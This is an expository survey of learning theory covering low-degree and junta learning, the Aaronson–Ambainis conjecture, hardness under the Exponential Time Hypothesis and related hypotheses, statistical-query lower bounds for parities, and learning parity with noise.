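At d = 100, d log d is about 460, while d^(3/2) · √(log d) is about 2,150. The lower bound of 2^d · log n has an exponent proportional to d, so for fixed ε the exponents of the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of order log d.

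At small degrees, the new bounds give no usable number of examples. Neither paper specifies its constant K, and the theorem raises K to the power 2d. Even if K = 1, Ivanisvili's bound includes the factor (d^27)^(2d), which is 3 × 10³² at degree 2 and 2 × 10⁷⁷ at degree 3. A function of 100 Boolean inputs has only 1.3 × 10³⁰ values. With the exponent 2.943 in place of 27, and K still 1, the factor is about 3,500 at degree 2 and 270 million at degree 3. For 1,000 inputs and a squared error of 0.1, the theorem would then require 2.8 billion examples at degree 2, while the plain low-degree algorithm needs 5 million.

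### Functions of almost low degree

The inequality applies only if f has degree at most d exactly. Eskenazis and colleagues replace that assumption with one about sparsity. Suppose that all but η of f's Fourier weight lies on some m₀ sets, which the learner does not know, and that all but t lies on sets of at most d inputs. They prove that

(18 m₀/ε) · ln(2N/δ)

random examples are enough for a squared error of η + t + ε.

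Discarding small estimates explains this bound too. The learner estimates every coefficient up to degree d to within b = √(ε/(9m₀)) and discards estimates with magnitude below 2b. On each of the m₀ sets, the error is at most 3b either way, so the squared errors on these sets add up to at most ε. On any other set, the learner keeps an estimate only if the true coefficient has magnitude at least b, so keeping it adds no more error than discarding it would. These sets add at most η to the squared error, and the sets above degree d add t. With 1,000 inputs, m₀ = 50 important sets, d = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner uses about 204,000 examples.

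If the learner knows only that f is bounded and has weight t above degree d, the guarantee is much weaker, with an error of order d² log d/log(1/t). Even if the constant in this bound is 1, an error of 0.1 at degree 2 requires t to be about 10^(−12). For ±1-valued functions, the error is only about t · √d.

### Computing time

Discarding and rounding reduce the number of examples, but the learner must still compute an estimate for every set of at most d inputs, because any of the estimates might be large. The running time therefore remains of order n^d. For ±1-valued functions of 1,000 inputs, a computer that adds up 10 billion products per second needs 48 seconds at degree 3, 17 hours at degree 4 and 1.8 years at degree 5. Over the same range, the number of examples rises only from 2,900 to 68,000.

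Membership queries avoid this problem. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) points out that Bshouty's exact learner for trees of depth d works for every ±1-valued function of degree d. The paper uses this learner to test whether an unknown function has degree at most d, in time polynomial in 2^d and n.

For bounded functions, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality determines how low to set the threshold in a search for heavy coefficients. At degree 3, the coefficients below θ = ε²/B³ have total weight at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and the smallest possible B, θ is 0.0025, and Feldman's search for sets of at most three inputs takes on the order of 10⁸ queries for n = 1,000. This is about the same as the number of random examples listed in the table, but the learner does not have to check 167 million sets.

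### An influential input in every bounded low-degree function

A learner with queries can also search for important inputs, of which there are only n. It queries f at a random string, flips input i and queries again. The squared difference, averaged over random strings and divided by 4, is the influence of i. This search works well only if some input has a noticeable influence.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every bounded function of low degree has such an input. For ±1-valued functions this followed from earlier work on decision trees, but for general bounded functions the known lower bounds on the largest influence shrank exponentially with d. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, settled the question in November. If f has degree at most d and values in [−1, 1], some input has influence at least

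c · Var(f)^(5/2) / d⁶, with c ≈ 0.00008,

where Var(f) is the sum of all the squared coefficients except the one on the empty set. AI models found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

The proof gives each input a weight at each string, such that flipping any group of inputs changes f by at most the group's total weight. For the selector, a weight of 2 on each of the two inputs that the rule reads at that string is enough. Every bounded function of degree d has such weights with a total of at most π²d² at each string. Turturean shows that some input then has influence at least of order Var(f)^(5/2)/(L·K²), where K is the largest total weight at any string and L is the average change in f from flipping an input, summed over all inputs. Since L is at most 4d² and K is at most π²d², L·K² is at most of order d⁶.

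The theorem is useful to a learner because influences can be large even when every coefficient is small. For example, a selector in which nine inputs choose among 512 others has degree 10, and all its nonzero coefficients have size 1/512, so a search for heavy coefficients must use a threshold that low. But each of the nine choosing inputs has influence 1/2. If the selector is hidden among 1,000 inputs, 20 pairs of queries per input, or 40,000 queries in all, are enough to identify the nine with about 98% confidence. The largest coefficient can fall exponentially with the degree, but the theorem guarantees that the largest influence falls only polynomially, for bounded functions too.

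The learner can then build a decision tree by testing the most influential input and repeating the search on each branch. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, use the fact that each test lowers the average total influence, which starts at no more than d, by the influence of the input tested. If the learner stops on a branch when the variance there is at most ε, the average path has at most d⁷/(c · ε^(5/2)) tests, whatever n is. This bounds the average path length, but the size of the tree can be exponential in that length. The theorem also does not reduce the number of random examples that the Eskenazis–Ivanisvili theorem requires.

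The conjecture arose in quantum computing, where an algorithm queries the bits of its input x. The probability that a quantum algorithm accepts x after T queries is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* how a classical algorithm can approximate this probability for most x by reading the most influential bit, fixing it and repeating. This algorithm already knows the polynomial and queries only the bits of x. The bounds on classical simulation therefore do not count the queries a learner makes to find f(x) at a known x.

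For functions with a moderate number of inputs, the constant makes the theorem weaker than a trivial bound. The influences sum to at least Var(f), so some input has influence at least Var(f)/n. At degree 2, even with the largest possible variance of 1, Turturean's bound exceeds Var(f)/n only when f has more than about 800,000 inputs. He notes that known inequalities would improve the constant by a factor of 8, which would lower this threshold to about 100,000 inputs.

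## Finding a few relevant variables among many: learning juntas

A k-junta is a function of n inputs that depends on at most k of them. Avrim Blum posed the problem of learning juntas in 1994 as a simple model of learning from data that is mostly irrelevant. *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) gives the example of a long DNA sequence whose label depends on a small, unknown part of it.

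Learning juntas has been called the most important open question in learning under the uniform distribution, because other problems depend on it. A decision tree with k leaves tests fewer than k inputs, so it is a junta, and a DNF with few terms is close to one. Any polynomial-time algorithm that learns trees or DNFs of slowly growing size from random examples would also learn juntas on a slowly growing number of variables.

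### Binary search with membership queries

Blum and Pat Langley pointed out that queries make the problem easy. Suppose n = 1,000 and the learner has two strings x and y with different outputs. It queries a string that takes its first 500 inputs from y and the rest from x. If the output is still f(x), the change from f(x) to f(y) happens among inputs 501 to 1,000. If not, it happens among the first 500. Each further query halves the range, so after ten queries the learner has two strings that differ in one input and give different outputs.

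The selector hidden among 1,000 inputs outputs −x₃₇₅ when x₁ = +1 and outputs x₈₈₈ when x₁ = −1. Let x have x₁ = x₃₇₅ = +1 and x₈₈₈ = −1, and let y have y₁ = −1 and y₈₈₈ = +1, so that f(x) = −1 and f(y) = +1. The function outputs −1 on the mixed strings that take their first 500, 750 or 875 inputs from y and the rest from x, and +1 on the one that takes its first 937 from y. Six more queries narrow the change down to input 888.

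To find the other relevant inputs, the learner looks for two strings that agree on every relevant input found so far but still give different outputs. A binary search between them changes only inputs on which they differ, so it ends at a new relevant input. One batch of random queries can supply all the pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, a batch of 2^k · ln(2^k/δ) strings contains every setting of the k relevant inputs. If an input were still missing, the batch would contain two strings that agree on the inputs found so far and give different outputs. The learner can therefore stop when no such pair remains. The total is

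2^k · ln(2^k/δ) + k · log₂ n

queries, with log₂ n rounded up. For k = 5, n = 1,000 and 99% confidence, that is 259 + 50 = 309 queries. A million inputs would add only 50 more.

Learning the hidden selector takes 84 queries in total, compared with 64,064 for the bucket method, but unlike the bucket method, the binary search assumes that f is a junta. Once the learner knows the three relevant inputs, it also has the outputs for all eight of their settings, and these determine every Fourier coefficient exactly. The factor 2^k is unavoidable, because a function that is −1 at only one setting of its k inputs looks constant until the learner queries that setting.

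The search is fragile if f is only close to a junta. When every variable shifts a real-valued output slightly, almost any two strings give different outputs, so the search can end at a variable that hardly matters.

### Exhaustive search with random examples

A learner with random examples cannot query the strings between x and y, but it can check every set of k inputs and reject a set if two examples agree on those inputs but have different outputs. For k = 5 and n = 1,000, there are about 8.25 × 10¹² sets. At a billion sets per second, the search takes 2.3 hours, but for k = 10 it takes more than 8 million years.

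The number of examples is again not the obstacle, since about 1,800 are enough to identify a 5-junta exactly with 99% confidence.

For several years, improvements on n^k were small. Adam Kalai and Yishay Mansour reduced the exponent from k by an amount of order k^(1/4), and Mansour later increased the reduction to order √k. Mossel and colleagues were the first to reduce the exponent by a constant factor.

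### Two ways to find one relevant input

A learner that can find one relevant input can find them all. Once it has found one, say x₁, it splits its examples by the value of x₁. Each group consists of random examples of a function with at most k − 1 relevant inputs, so the learner can run the same procedure on each group and repeat. This takes at most k · 2^k runs, so the extra work depends on k but hardly on n.

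One way to find a relevant input is to estimate the Fourier coefficients on all small sets, as the low-degree algorithm does. The coefficients of a ±1-valued k-junta are integer multiples of 2^(1−k), so rounding gives their exact values if the estimates are close enough. If f̂(S) is not zero, f depends on every input in S. Checking all sets of up to t inputs takes about n^t steps, ignoring factors that depend on k.

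For most juntas, the single-input coefficients are enough to find the relevant inputs. If f is monotone, meaning that turning an input on never turns the output off, every relevant input has a nonzero single-input coefficient. For a random function of ten inputs, any given single-input coefficient is zero with probability about 2.5%. The hard cases are functions like the parity of k inputs, whose only nonzero coefficient is on all k of them.

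Parities are easy to learn by solving linear equations modulo 2, and the same method covers many other functions. Write −1 as the bit 1 and +1 as the bit 0. Every Boolean function is then a sum, modulo 2, of products of input bits. For example,

f = b₁b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅ (modulo 2)

has degree 2 in this form, though its Fourier degree is 5. If f has degree at most β modulo 2, the learner can treat every product of up to β inputs as a new input. In terms of the new inputs f is a parity, so each example gives one linear equation. There are about n^β unknowns, and solving the equations takes about n^(ωβ) steps. Here ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, the power of n that governs the time to multiply two n-by-n matrices.

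In the example with n = 1,000, the learner has to solve for 500,501 unknowns. A Fourier search has to check sets of up to three inputs, because the smallest set with a nonzero coefficient is {3, 4, 5}.

### Why one of the two always works

Mossel and colleagues prove that at least one of the two methods works for every function. If f is a nonconstant function of k inputs and t is greater than 2k/3, then either f has a nonzero coefficient on some set of 1 to t − 1 inputs, or its degree modulo 2 is at most k − t (or at most 1 when t = k).

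To see why, suppose that all the coefficients on sets of 1 to t − 1 inputs are zero, and let h be f multiplied by the parity of all k inputs. This multiplication moves the coefficient on each set S to the complement of S.

If f is balanced, meaning that it outputs +1 and −1 equally often, its coefficient on the empty set is also zero, so all the nonzero coefficients of h lie on sets of at most k − t inputs. The degree of h modulo 2 cannot exceed its Fourier degree, because h written in bits has whole-number coefficients, and reducing them modulo 2 only removes terms. Multiplying h by the parity gives f. In bits, this adds b₁ + … + b_k modulo 2, which has degree 1, so f has degree at most max(k − t, 1) modulo 2.

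If f is not balanced, let c be its coefficient on the empty set, which is neither 0 nor ±1. Then h is c times the parity of all k inputs plus a remainder q of degree at most k − t. The only values q takes are 1 + c and 1 − c where h = +1, and −1 + c and −1 − c where h = −1. Some cubic polynomial p sends the first pair to +1 and the second pair to −1, so p(q) equals h on every string. Since p(q) has degree at most 3(k − t) and h has degree k, t must be at most 2k/3, which contradicts the choice of t.

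The bound 2k/3 is the best possible. The function of three inputs that is true when x₂ differs from both x₁ and x₃ attains it. This function is true on a quarter of the strings, and its single-input coefficients are all zero, but its coefficients on pairs are not.

For k = 5 and n = 1,000, the theorem with t = 4 implies that the learner has to check only sets of up to three inputs. If all their coefficients are zero, f is a parity or the negation of one, and about a thousand examples identify it. The learner therefore estimates 167 million coefficients instead of testing 8.25 × 10¹² sets of five inputs. Estimating a coefficient accurately enough to round it to its exact value takes about 46,000 examples, while about ten are usually enough to rule out a wrong set of five, so the Fourier search does about a tenth of the work of exhaustive search. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies this advantage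 by roughly 100.

### The effect of the new matrix multiplication exponent

In general the learner does not know which method will work, so it tries both. The Fourier search takes about n^t steps and the equations about n^(ω(k−t)). The two are equal when t = ωk/(ω + 1), so the total is

n^(ωk/(ω+1)),

times a factor polynomial in n and 2^k. In 2003 the best bound on ω was 2.376, which gave n^(0.704k).

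OpenAI showed in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) already uses this bound for finding triangles in graphs. With ω = 9/4, the exponent becomes 9k/13, or about 0.692k, and the two methods take about the same time on some functions of 13 inputs. For example, let f be the AND of four inputs, added modulo 2 to the parity of nine others. The smallest set with a nonzero Fourier coefficient has nine inputs, so searching up to that size takes about n⁹ steps. The degree of f modulo 2 is four, so solving the equations also takes about (n⁴)^(9/4) = n⁹ steps.

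The new exponent speeds up the algorithm very little, reducing the bound by a factor of about 2 for n = 1,000 and k = 10. Mossel and colleagues had noted that a quadratic-time method for multiplying matrices would give n^(2k/3). In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so no such method exists. Kalai had suggested another route to n^(2k/3), asking whether a balanced function with no nonzero coefficients on sets smaller than 2k/3 always becomes a parity after the learner fixes at most 2k/3 of its inputs.

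### Valiant's faster search

In 2012 Gregory Valiant used matrix multiplication to speed up the Fourier search itself. A simplified version of his method shows why this is faster. Suppose f has a nonzero coefficient on a set S of t inputs, and split S into three parts of t/3 inputs each. There are about n^(t/3) candidates for each part.

1. For each example x, compute w(x), the sum of the parities of all sets of t/3 inputs, each with a random sign that stays the same for all examples.
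2. For each pair of candidates T and U, average f(x) · w(x) · χ_T(x) · χ_U(x) over the examples.
3. Look for a pair with an average clearly different from zero, and try every candidate for the third part.

If T and U are two of the parts of S, the average contains f̂(S), because w contains the parity of the third part. The random signs make it unlikely that other coefficients cancel it. The rest of w adds noise of order √(n^(t/3)/m) for m examples, so m must be about n^(t/3) times a factor that depends on k. Step 2 then multiplies two square matrices with about n^(t/3) rows, which takes n^(ωt/3) steps, compared with n^t for checking the sets one by one.

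This search also works when some of the labels are wrong, because random errors shrink the coefficients without making them zero. The linear equations require correct labels, so with noisy labels the learner has to search sets of up to k inputs, which takes time n^(ωk/3). With correct labels, it can combine the fast search with the equations. Their running times are equal when ωt/3 = ω(k − t), or t = 3k/4, which gives a total of n^(ωk/4).

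| Method | Labels | Exponent of n | With ω = 2.376 | With ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | correct or noisy | k | k | k |
| Mossel and colleagues | correct | ωk/(ω + 1) | 0.704k | 0.692k |
| Valiant | correct | ωk/4 | 0.594k | 0.563k |
| Valiant | noisy | ωk/3 | 0.792k | 0.75k |

For 1,000 inputs and k = 12, exhaustive search takes about 10³⁶ steps. The algorithm of Mossel and colleagues takes about 10²⁵ and Valiant's about 10²⁰, still far too many to run.

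Recent surveys still give the older rounded figures. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) lists n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k) as the state of the art for correct labels, and describes finding an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than k as a major open problem. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) gives Valiant's n^(0.8k) for noisy labels. It also describes a quantum learner that receives superpositions of examples and finds a k-junta in time 2^(6k) times a polynomial in n, without searching over sets of variables.

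Learning juntas reduces to learning parities from noisy labels, according to *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025), so a much faster algorithm for noisy parities would also give a much faster one for juntas.

### Examples from an arbitrary distribution

These algorithms need uniformly random strings. Servedio reports that no algorithm much faster than n^k is known if the examples can come from any distribution. With queries, the problem stays easy under every distribution, as long as f is a junta on the whole cube.

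*Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) gives a reason to think that the n^k barrier is real. Under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also covers algorithms that make random choices, no algorithm can return a k-junta with error of order 1/n in time n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. A stronger hypothesis about SAT rules out time n^(k−λ) for every constant λ > 0, so the lower bound almost matches the running time of exhaustive search. Both bounds hold even if the learner receives a circuit for f and a program that generates the examples, and knows that f is an OR of k inputs on those examples.

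The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks whether k of n given sets together contain every element. A simple version of the reduction uses one input bit per set and turns each element into a string with a 1 for every set that contains it. The distribution produces the all-zero string with probability 1/2 and the string of a random element otherwise, and f is the OR of all n inputs. If k sets cover all the elements, the OR of the corresponding k inputs equals f on every string the distribution produces. Conversely, suppose a k-junta equals f on all these strings. For each element, it must read some input where the element's string differs from the all-zero string, so its k inputs form a cover. With M elements, a mistake on any of these strings gives an error of at least 1/(2M), so a junta with smaller error equals f on all of them.

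The problem is hard because the learner's output must use only k inputs. Without that requirement, the learner could return f itself. Queries don't help, because the learner can already compute f at any string. The binary search fails because f is a k-junta only on the strings that the distribution produces. The search also queries strings between those, where f depends on all n inputs.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves

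The two algorithms that refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, solve 3-SAT with v variables in 2^(O(v log log v/√log v)) steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that both algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length. Both are also deterministic, so they refute the randomized hypothesis and the stronger one too. These refutations remove the support for both bounds above.

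The refutation has not produced a faster junta learner, because the proof turns SAT formulas into junta problems, not the reverse. Even for 3-SAT, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, said that the research built on it would not simply disappear, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Much of the work on juntas can be rebuilt if set cover can be shown to be hard for another reason, because the step from set cover to juntas does not use the hypothesis.

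One such reason is the difficulty of finding a clique, a group of k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. To turn this into a covering problem, we take k slots, each to be filled with one vertex, and make one set for every choice of slot and vertex. For each slot, we add an element that belongs to all of that slot's sets and no other sets, so k sets can cover everything only if they fill every slot. Then, for every two slots i and j and every two unconnected vertices u and v, we add an element that belongs to all the sets of both slots except the one that puts u in i and the one that puts v in j. The k sets cover all the elements exactly when they fill the slots with a clique. A junta learner running in time n^(o(k)) could therefore be used to find cliques about as fast.

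*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes two open hypotheses about cliques. Stefan Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis, which concerns graphs arranged in a k-by-k grid, implies that finding a clique of size k takes more than F(k) · n^(o(k)) steps for every computable function F. The weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], rules out only algorithms that take F(k) · n^c steps for a constant c.

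SAT itself still supports some bounds. One reduction splits the v variables of a formula into k blocks and makes one set for each setting of each block. Each set contains an element for its block and an element for every clause that its setting satisfies. A cover by k sets then gives a satisfying assignment. This works for clauses of any length, so the bound n^(k−λ) follows from the hypothesis that SAT with unlimited clause length takes about 2^v steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues note that this hypothesis is still open.

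One proposal is to base the hardness of learning juntas on an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT with v variables cannot be solved in 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. Dividing the variables into k = √v blocks gives a junta problem with about 2^k inputs. A learner that took n^(k^0.99) steps on problems with k close to log₂ n would therefore violate the hypothesis.

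| Hypothesis | Status | Running time ruled out for a learner that must return a k-junta |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | refuted | n^(o(k)) |
| Its strong version, for SAT with clauses of fixed length | refuted | n^(k−λ) |
| SAT with clauses of any length takes about 2^v steps | open | n^(k−λ) |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | open | n^(k^(1−ε)), for k close to log₂ n |
| k×k Clique Hypothesis | open | F(k) · n^(o(k)) |
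| FPT ≠ W[1] | open | F(k) · n^c |

The learner may be randomized, so each open hypothesis must hold for randomized algorithms too. The error must be below 1/(2M), and the running times omit factors polynomial in M.

It is uncertain how long the open hypotheses will last. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) refutes that hypothesis and lists three other central ones that AI systems helped to refute within weeks.

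The refutation changes little under the uniform distribution, because the evidence for hardness there never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The evidence is an unconditional theorem about statistical queries and the fact that, in three decades, no one has found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

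## Why statistical queries cannot find parities

Gaussian elimination finds a parity because it treats each example as an exact linear equation. Most other learners that work from random examples, including the low-degree algorithm and the Fourier search for juntas, only estimate averages. Michael Kearns defined the statistical-query model in 1993 to study such learners. The proof that parities are hard for them relies on no unproven assumption.

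### Kearns's model

The property in a statistical query is a function q(x, y) that takes a string x and a label y and returns +1 or −1. The reply can be any value within the tolerance τ of the average of q(x, f(x)), so a guarantee must hold for every such reply. Learning is efficient if the number of queries, 1/τ and the time to compute q are all polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of f.

Every query splits into two parts, by an identity that Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, credits to Bshouty and Feldman. Since f(x) is +1 or −1,

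q(x, f(x)) = (q(x, 1) + q(x, −1))/2 + f(x) · (q(x, 1) − q(x, −1))/2.

The first part does not involve f, so a learner that knows the distribution of x can compute its average without a query. A query therefore gives information about f only through the average of f(x)g(x), where the learner chooses q, and g(x) = (q(x, 1) − q(x, −1))/2 takes values in {−1, 0, 1}.

This split also explains why the model is useful. If random errors flip each label with probability η, the first part does not change and the average of f(x)g(x) is multiplied by 1 − 2η. With 10% of the labels wrong, the learner divides the measured correlation by 0.8 and needs about 1.6 times as many examples for the same accuracy. Kearns proved that any class of functions learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from noisy labels, at any noise rate below 1/2. He also showed that almost every learning algorithm known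 at the time, with the notable exception of those for parities, could be rewritten to use only statistical queries.

### The lower bound for parities

Let f = χ_S, where S is an unknown set of k of the n inputs, and let N be the number of such sets. The exact answer to a query is the sum of two averages. The first does not depend on S, and the second is the average of χ_S(x)g(x), which is the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S). By Parseval's identity, the squares of g's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For every other set S, the first average is within τ of the exact answer, so it is a valid reply.

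An adversary who always gives this reply lets the learner rule out at most 1/τ² sets per query. As long as two sets remain, the replies fit both of them. Identifying S therefore takes at least

(N − 1) · τ² queries.

For n = 1,000 and k = 5, there are 8.25 × 10¹² possible sets of k variables. With tolerance τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs at least 825 million queries.

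The problem is also hard without an adversary. If S is chosen at random, the chance that any of the learner's first million queries correlates with χ_S by more than 0.01 is at most 0.12%, even if the learner also makes random choices. Predicting the labels is hardly easier than identifying S, because a ±1-valued prediction rule that is right on 51% of the strings has a coefficient of 0.02 on S, and a single rule can have coefficients that large on at most 2,500 sets.

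The bound is fairly tight. The majority vote of 999 parities, none of which is a product of the others, has a coefficient of 0.025 on each of them. At τ = 0.01 one query can therefore test 999 sets at once, so about 8 billion queries are enough.

A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries but requires more examples to answer each one. Reyzin describes a version of the model in which each reply is the actual average over a batch of random examples, and the learner then needs on the order of N examples in total. By contrast, if the learner can use examples individually, 50 random ones determine the set of five inputs with more than 99% probability. Blum and colleagues point out that a tolerance of zero makes the model as strong as membership queries, because a learner can ask whether a particular labelled string ever occurs.

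### Other classes that contain many parities

The proof uses only the fact that parities are uncorrelated. Blum and colleagues extended the argument to every class of functions and every distribution. They defined the statistical-query dimension of a class as the largest number d of functions in the class whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³. If d is at least 16 and every query has tolerance at least d^(−1/3), a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to do noticeably better than chance.

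The dimension also gives an upper bound on the number of queries needed to learn slightly better than chance. A learner can store a longest possible list of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and query the correlation of f with each. At least one correlation must be noticeable, since otherwise f could be added to the list. So polynomially many queries are enough exactly when the dimension is polynomial, provided the learner is given the list.

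The class of small decision trees has a large statistical query dimension. A tree with 1,024 leaves can compute the parity of any ten inputs, and among 1,000 inputs there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. At τ = 0.01, a learner needs at least 2.6 × 10¹⁹ statistical queries to tell these trees apart. The same bound applies to DNF formulas with 512 terms, which can also compute these parities. The Kushilevitz–Mansour learner learns the trees in polynomial time, but it relies on pairs of membership queries that agree on most inputs.

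The bound holds however long the learner computes between queries, and it does not assume that factoring or SAT is hard. It applies only to learners that access f through statistical queries.

### Parities with noisy labels

Without noise, a learner can identify a parity on n bits from n membership queries, or from about n + 10 random examples using Gaussian elimination. With membership queries, the learner can tolerate noise by comparing many random pairs of strings that differ in one bit and taking a majority vote. Gaussian elimination needs equations with no errors. With n = 1,000 and 1% of the labels wrong, a set of 1,000 equations is free of errors about once in 23,000 tries, which is still manageable. With 10% wrong, the chance is about 10^(−46), too small for repeated tries to work.

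Learning parity with noise is the problem of finding a parity from random examples with randomly flipped labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) gives the first algorithm faster than trying all 2ⁿ parities. It uses the fact that a product of a few noisy labels still carries some information. If each label has correlation 0.8 with the true parity, the product of t labels has correlation 0.8^t with the true parity of the coordinatewise product of their input strings. The algorithm therefore tries to cancel most of the input coordinates by combining only a few examples.

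*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes the algorithm step by step. The version below ends with a Fourier transform instead of the paper's majority vote. Suppose n = 100 and 10% of the labels are wrong.

1. Divide the 100 positions into four blocks of 25.
2. Group the examples by their values in the last block. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible groups. In each group, choose one example, multiply its string and label into all the others, and discard it. The remaining strings now have only +1s in the last block.
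3. Do the same for the third block and then for the second.
4. The remaining strings can differ from all +1s only in the first block. Compute the correlation of the labels with all 2^25 parities of that block, and keep the largest.

Each final label is a product of eight original labels, so its correlation with the true parity is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. About 5,000 final examples are enough to identify the right parity. Each round uses at most 34 million examples, so the learner can start with 101 million, far fewer than the 10³⁰ candidate parities. It then repeats the procedure for the other three blocks.

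Smaller blocks need fewer examples but more multiplications. With ten blocks of ten, each round has only 1,024 groups, but the final labels are products of 512 originals and their correlation is about 10^(−50). The best choice is about (log n)/2 blocks, which takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and steps. If the parity involves only the first log n · log log n inputs, both numbers are polynomial in n, although no statistical-query algorithm can find such parities efficiently. This result was the first proof that some problems can be learned efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries.

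Kothari and colleagues report that no one has improved on this running time in more than 20 years. According to Servedio, most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and cryptographers base encryption schemes on that belief. The case closest to juntas, in which the parity involves only k inputs, also appears to be hard. No known algorithm solves it in time n^(o(k)), according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025).

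### Reductions to noisy parities

A fast algorithm for noisy parities would help with learning DNFs as well as juntas. According to Beretta's summary, Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved in 2006 that learning k-juntas or DNFs with 2^k terms under the uniform distribution reduces to learning parities of k inputs with noise. These DNFs include decision trees with 2^k leaves. The same reduction also covers parities with adversarial errors instead of random ones.

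The reduction isolates one Fourier coefficient at a time. The learner picks m random strings r₁, …, r_m and a sign bᵢ for each. For every example (x, y), it chooses a random subset of the strings, multiplies x by them coordinate by coordinate, and multiplies y by their signs. On average over the random subsets, the coefficient on a set T stays the same if χ_T(rᵢ) = bᵢ for every i, and otherwise becomes zero. The sets that meet this condition form a bucket, as in Levin's search for heavy coefficients, but the learner doesn't need membership queries.

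If only one coefficient remains, the new examples are exactly those of a noisy parity. The selector's four coefficients have size 1/2, so the noise rate is 25%. With m = 4 there are 16 buckets, and a given heavy set is alone in its bucket with probability at least 81%. For DNFs, which may have many small coefficients, the learner combines this method with boosting.

Beretta proved that learning a k-junta distribution from samples is as hard as learning a parity of k inputs with noise, up to factors polynomial in 2^k and n. A k-junta distribution is a distribution over strings in which the probability of a string depends on only k of its positions. To turn a noisy parity into such a distribution, the learner keeps the strings with label +1 and throws the labels away. Without noise, these are exactly the strings with an even number of −1s in S. In the other direction, the learner takes a string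 from such a distribution, flips position j with probability 1/2, and labels the string −1 if it flipped the position and +1 if it didn't. If j is in S, the result is a uniformly random string labelled with χ_S.

In the noisy k-XOR problem, each string has −1 in only k random positions, while the hidden parity may involve all n inputs. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies how many examples a learner needs if it can take n^(O(k)) steps. For n = 10,000, k = 5 and one label in 1,000 wrong, earlier methods needed roughly 100 million examples, and the paper's method needs roughly 10 million. The method searches for sets of at most about 1,000 examples whose strings multiply, position by position, to all +1s. The hidden parity then cancels, and the products of the labels show whether the labels follow a parity or are random.

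People often predict that a problem is hard if low-degree polynomials of the data cannot solve it. For this example, that test predicts that a learner needs about 10 billion examples, a thousand times more than it needs. The prediction fails because low-degree polynomials cannot carry out Gaussian elimination. Kothari and colleagues found a similar failure for dense noisy equations, where their algorithm beats a lower bound for another large family of methods, the sum-of-squares hierarchy. Hardness results for a restricted type of algorithm can therefore mislead about parities, which matters when people apply the statistical-query bound to neural networks.

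### Gradient descent as a statistical-query learner

Training adjusts each weight w of a network h in proportion to the derivative of its average error. For the squared error, that derivative is

2 E[h(x) · ∂h/∂w] − 2 E[f(x) · ∂h/∂w].

The labels enter only through the second term, which is a correlation between f and a function that depends on the current weights. Estimating the gradient for one weight at one step is therefore like making one statistical query, with the noise in the estimate corresponding to the tolerance. If f = χ_S, the second term is −2 times the Fourier coefficient of ∂h/∂w on S. This is tiny for almost every S, so the weights move in nearly the same way for almost every S.

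The number of steps needed depends on the number of weights. If the derivatives are between −1 and 1 and the noise hides correlations below 0.01, a network with a million weights could in principle rule out all 8.25 × 10¹² parities of five inputs in 825 steps. Each derivative at each step would have to correlate with a different group of 10,000 parities, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this.

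The theorem strictly applies to a stylised form of training, and the bounds fit most cleanly when training follows the exact average gradient plus independent Gaussian noise (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Real training uses small batches of examples. Barzilai and Shamir call the formal connection between the bounds and real training "tenuous", because the error in a batch's gradient is not adversarial and depends on the data (*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, 2026). With a batch of one, the gradient can contain the exact label of a single string. Abbe and Sandon used this to construct a network that learns parities by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, though its design is highly artificial.

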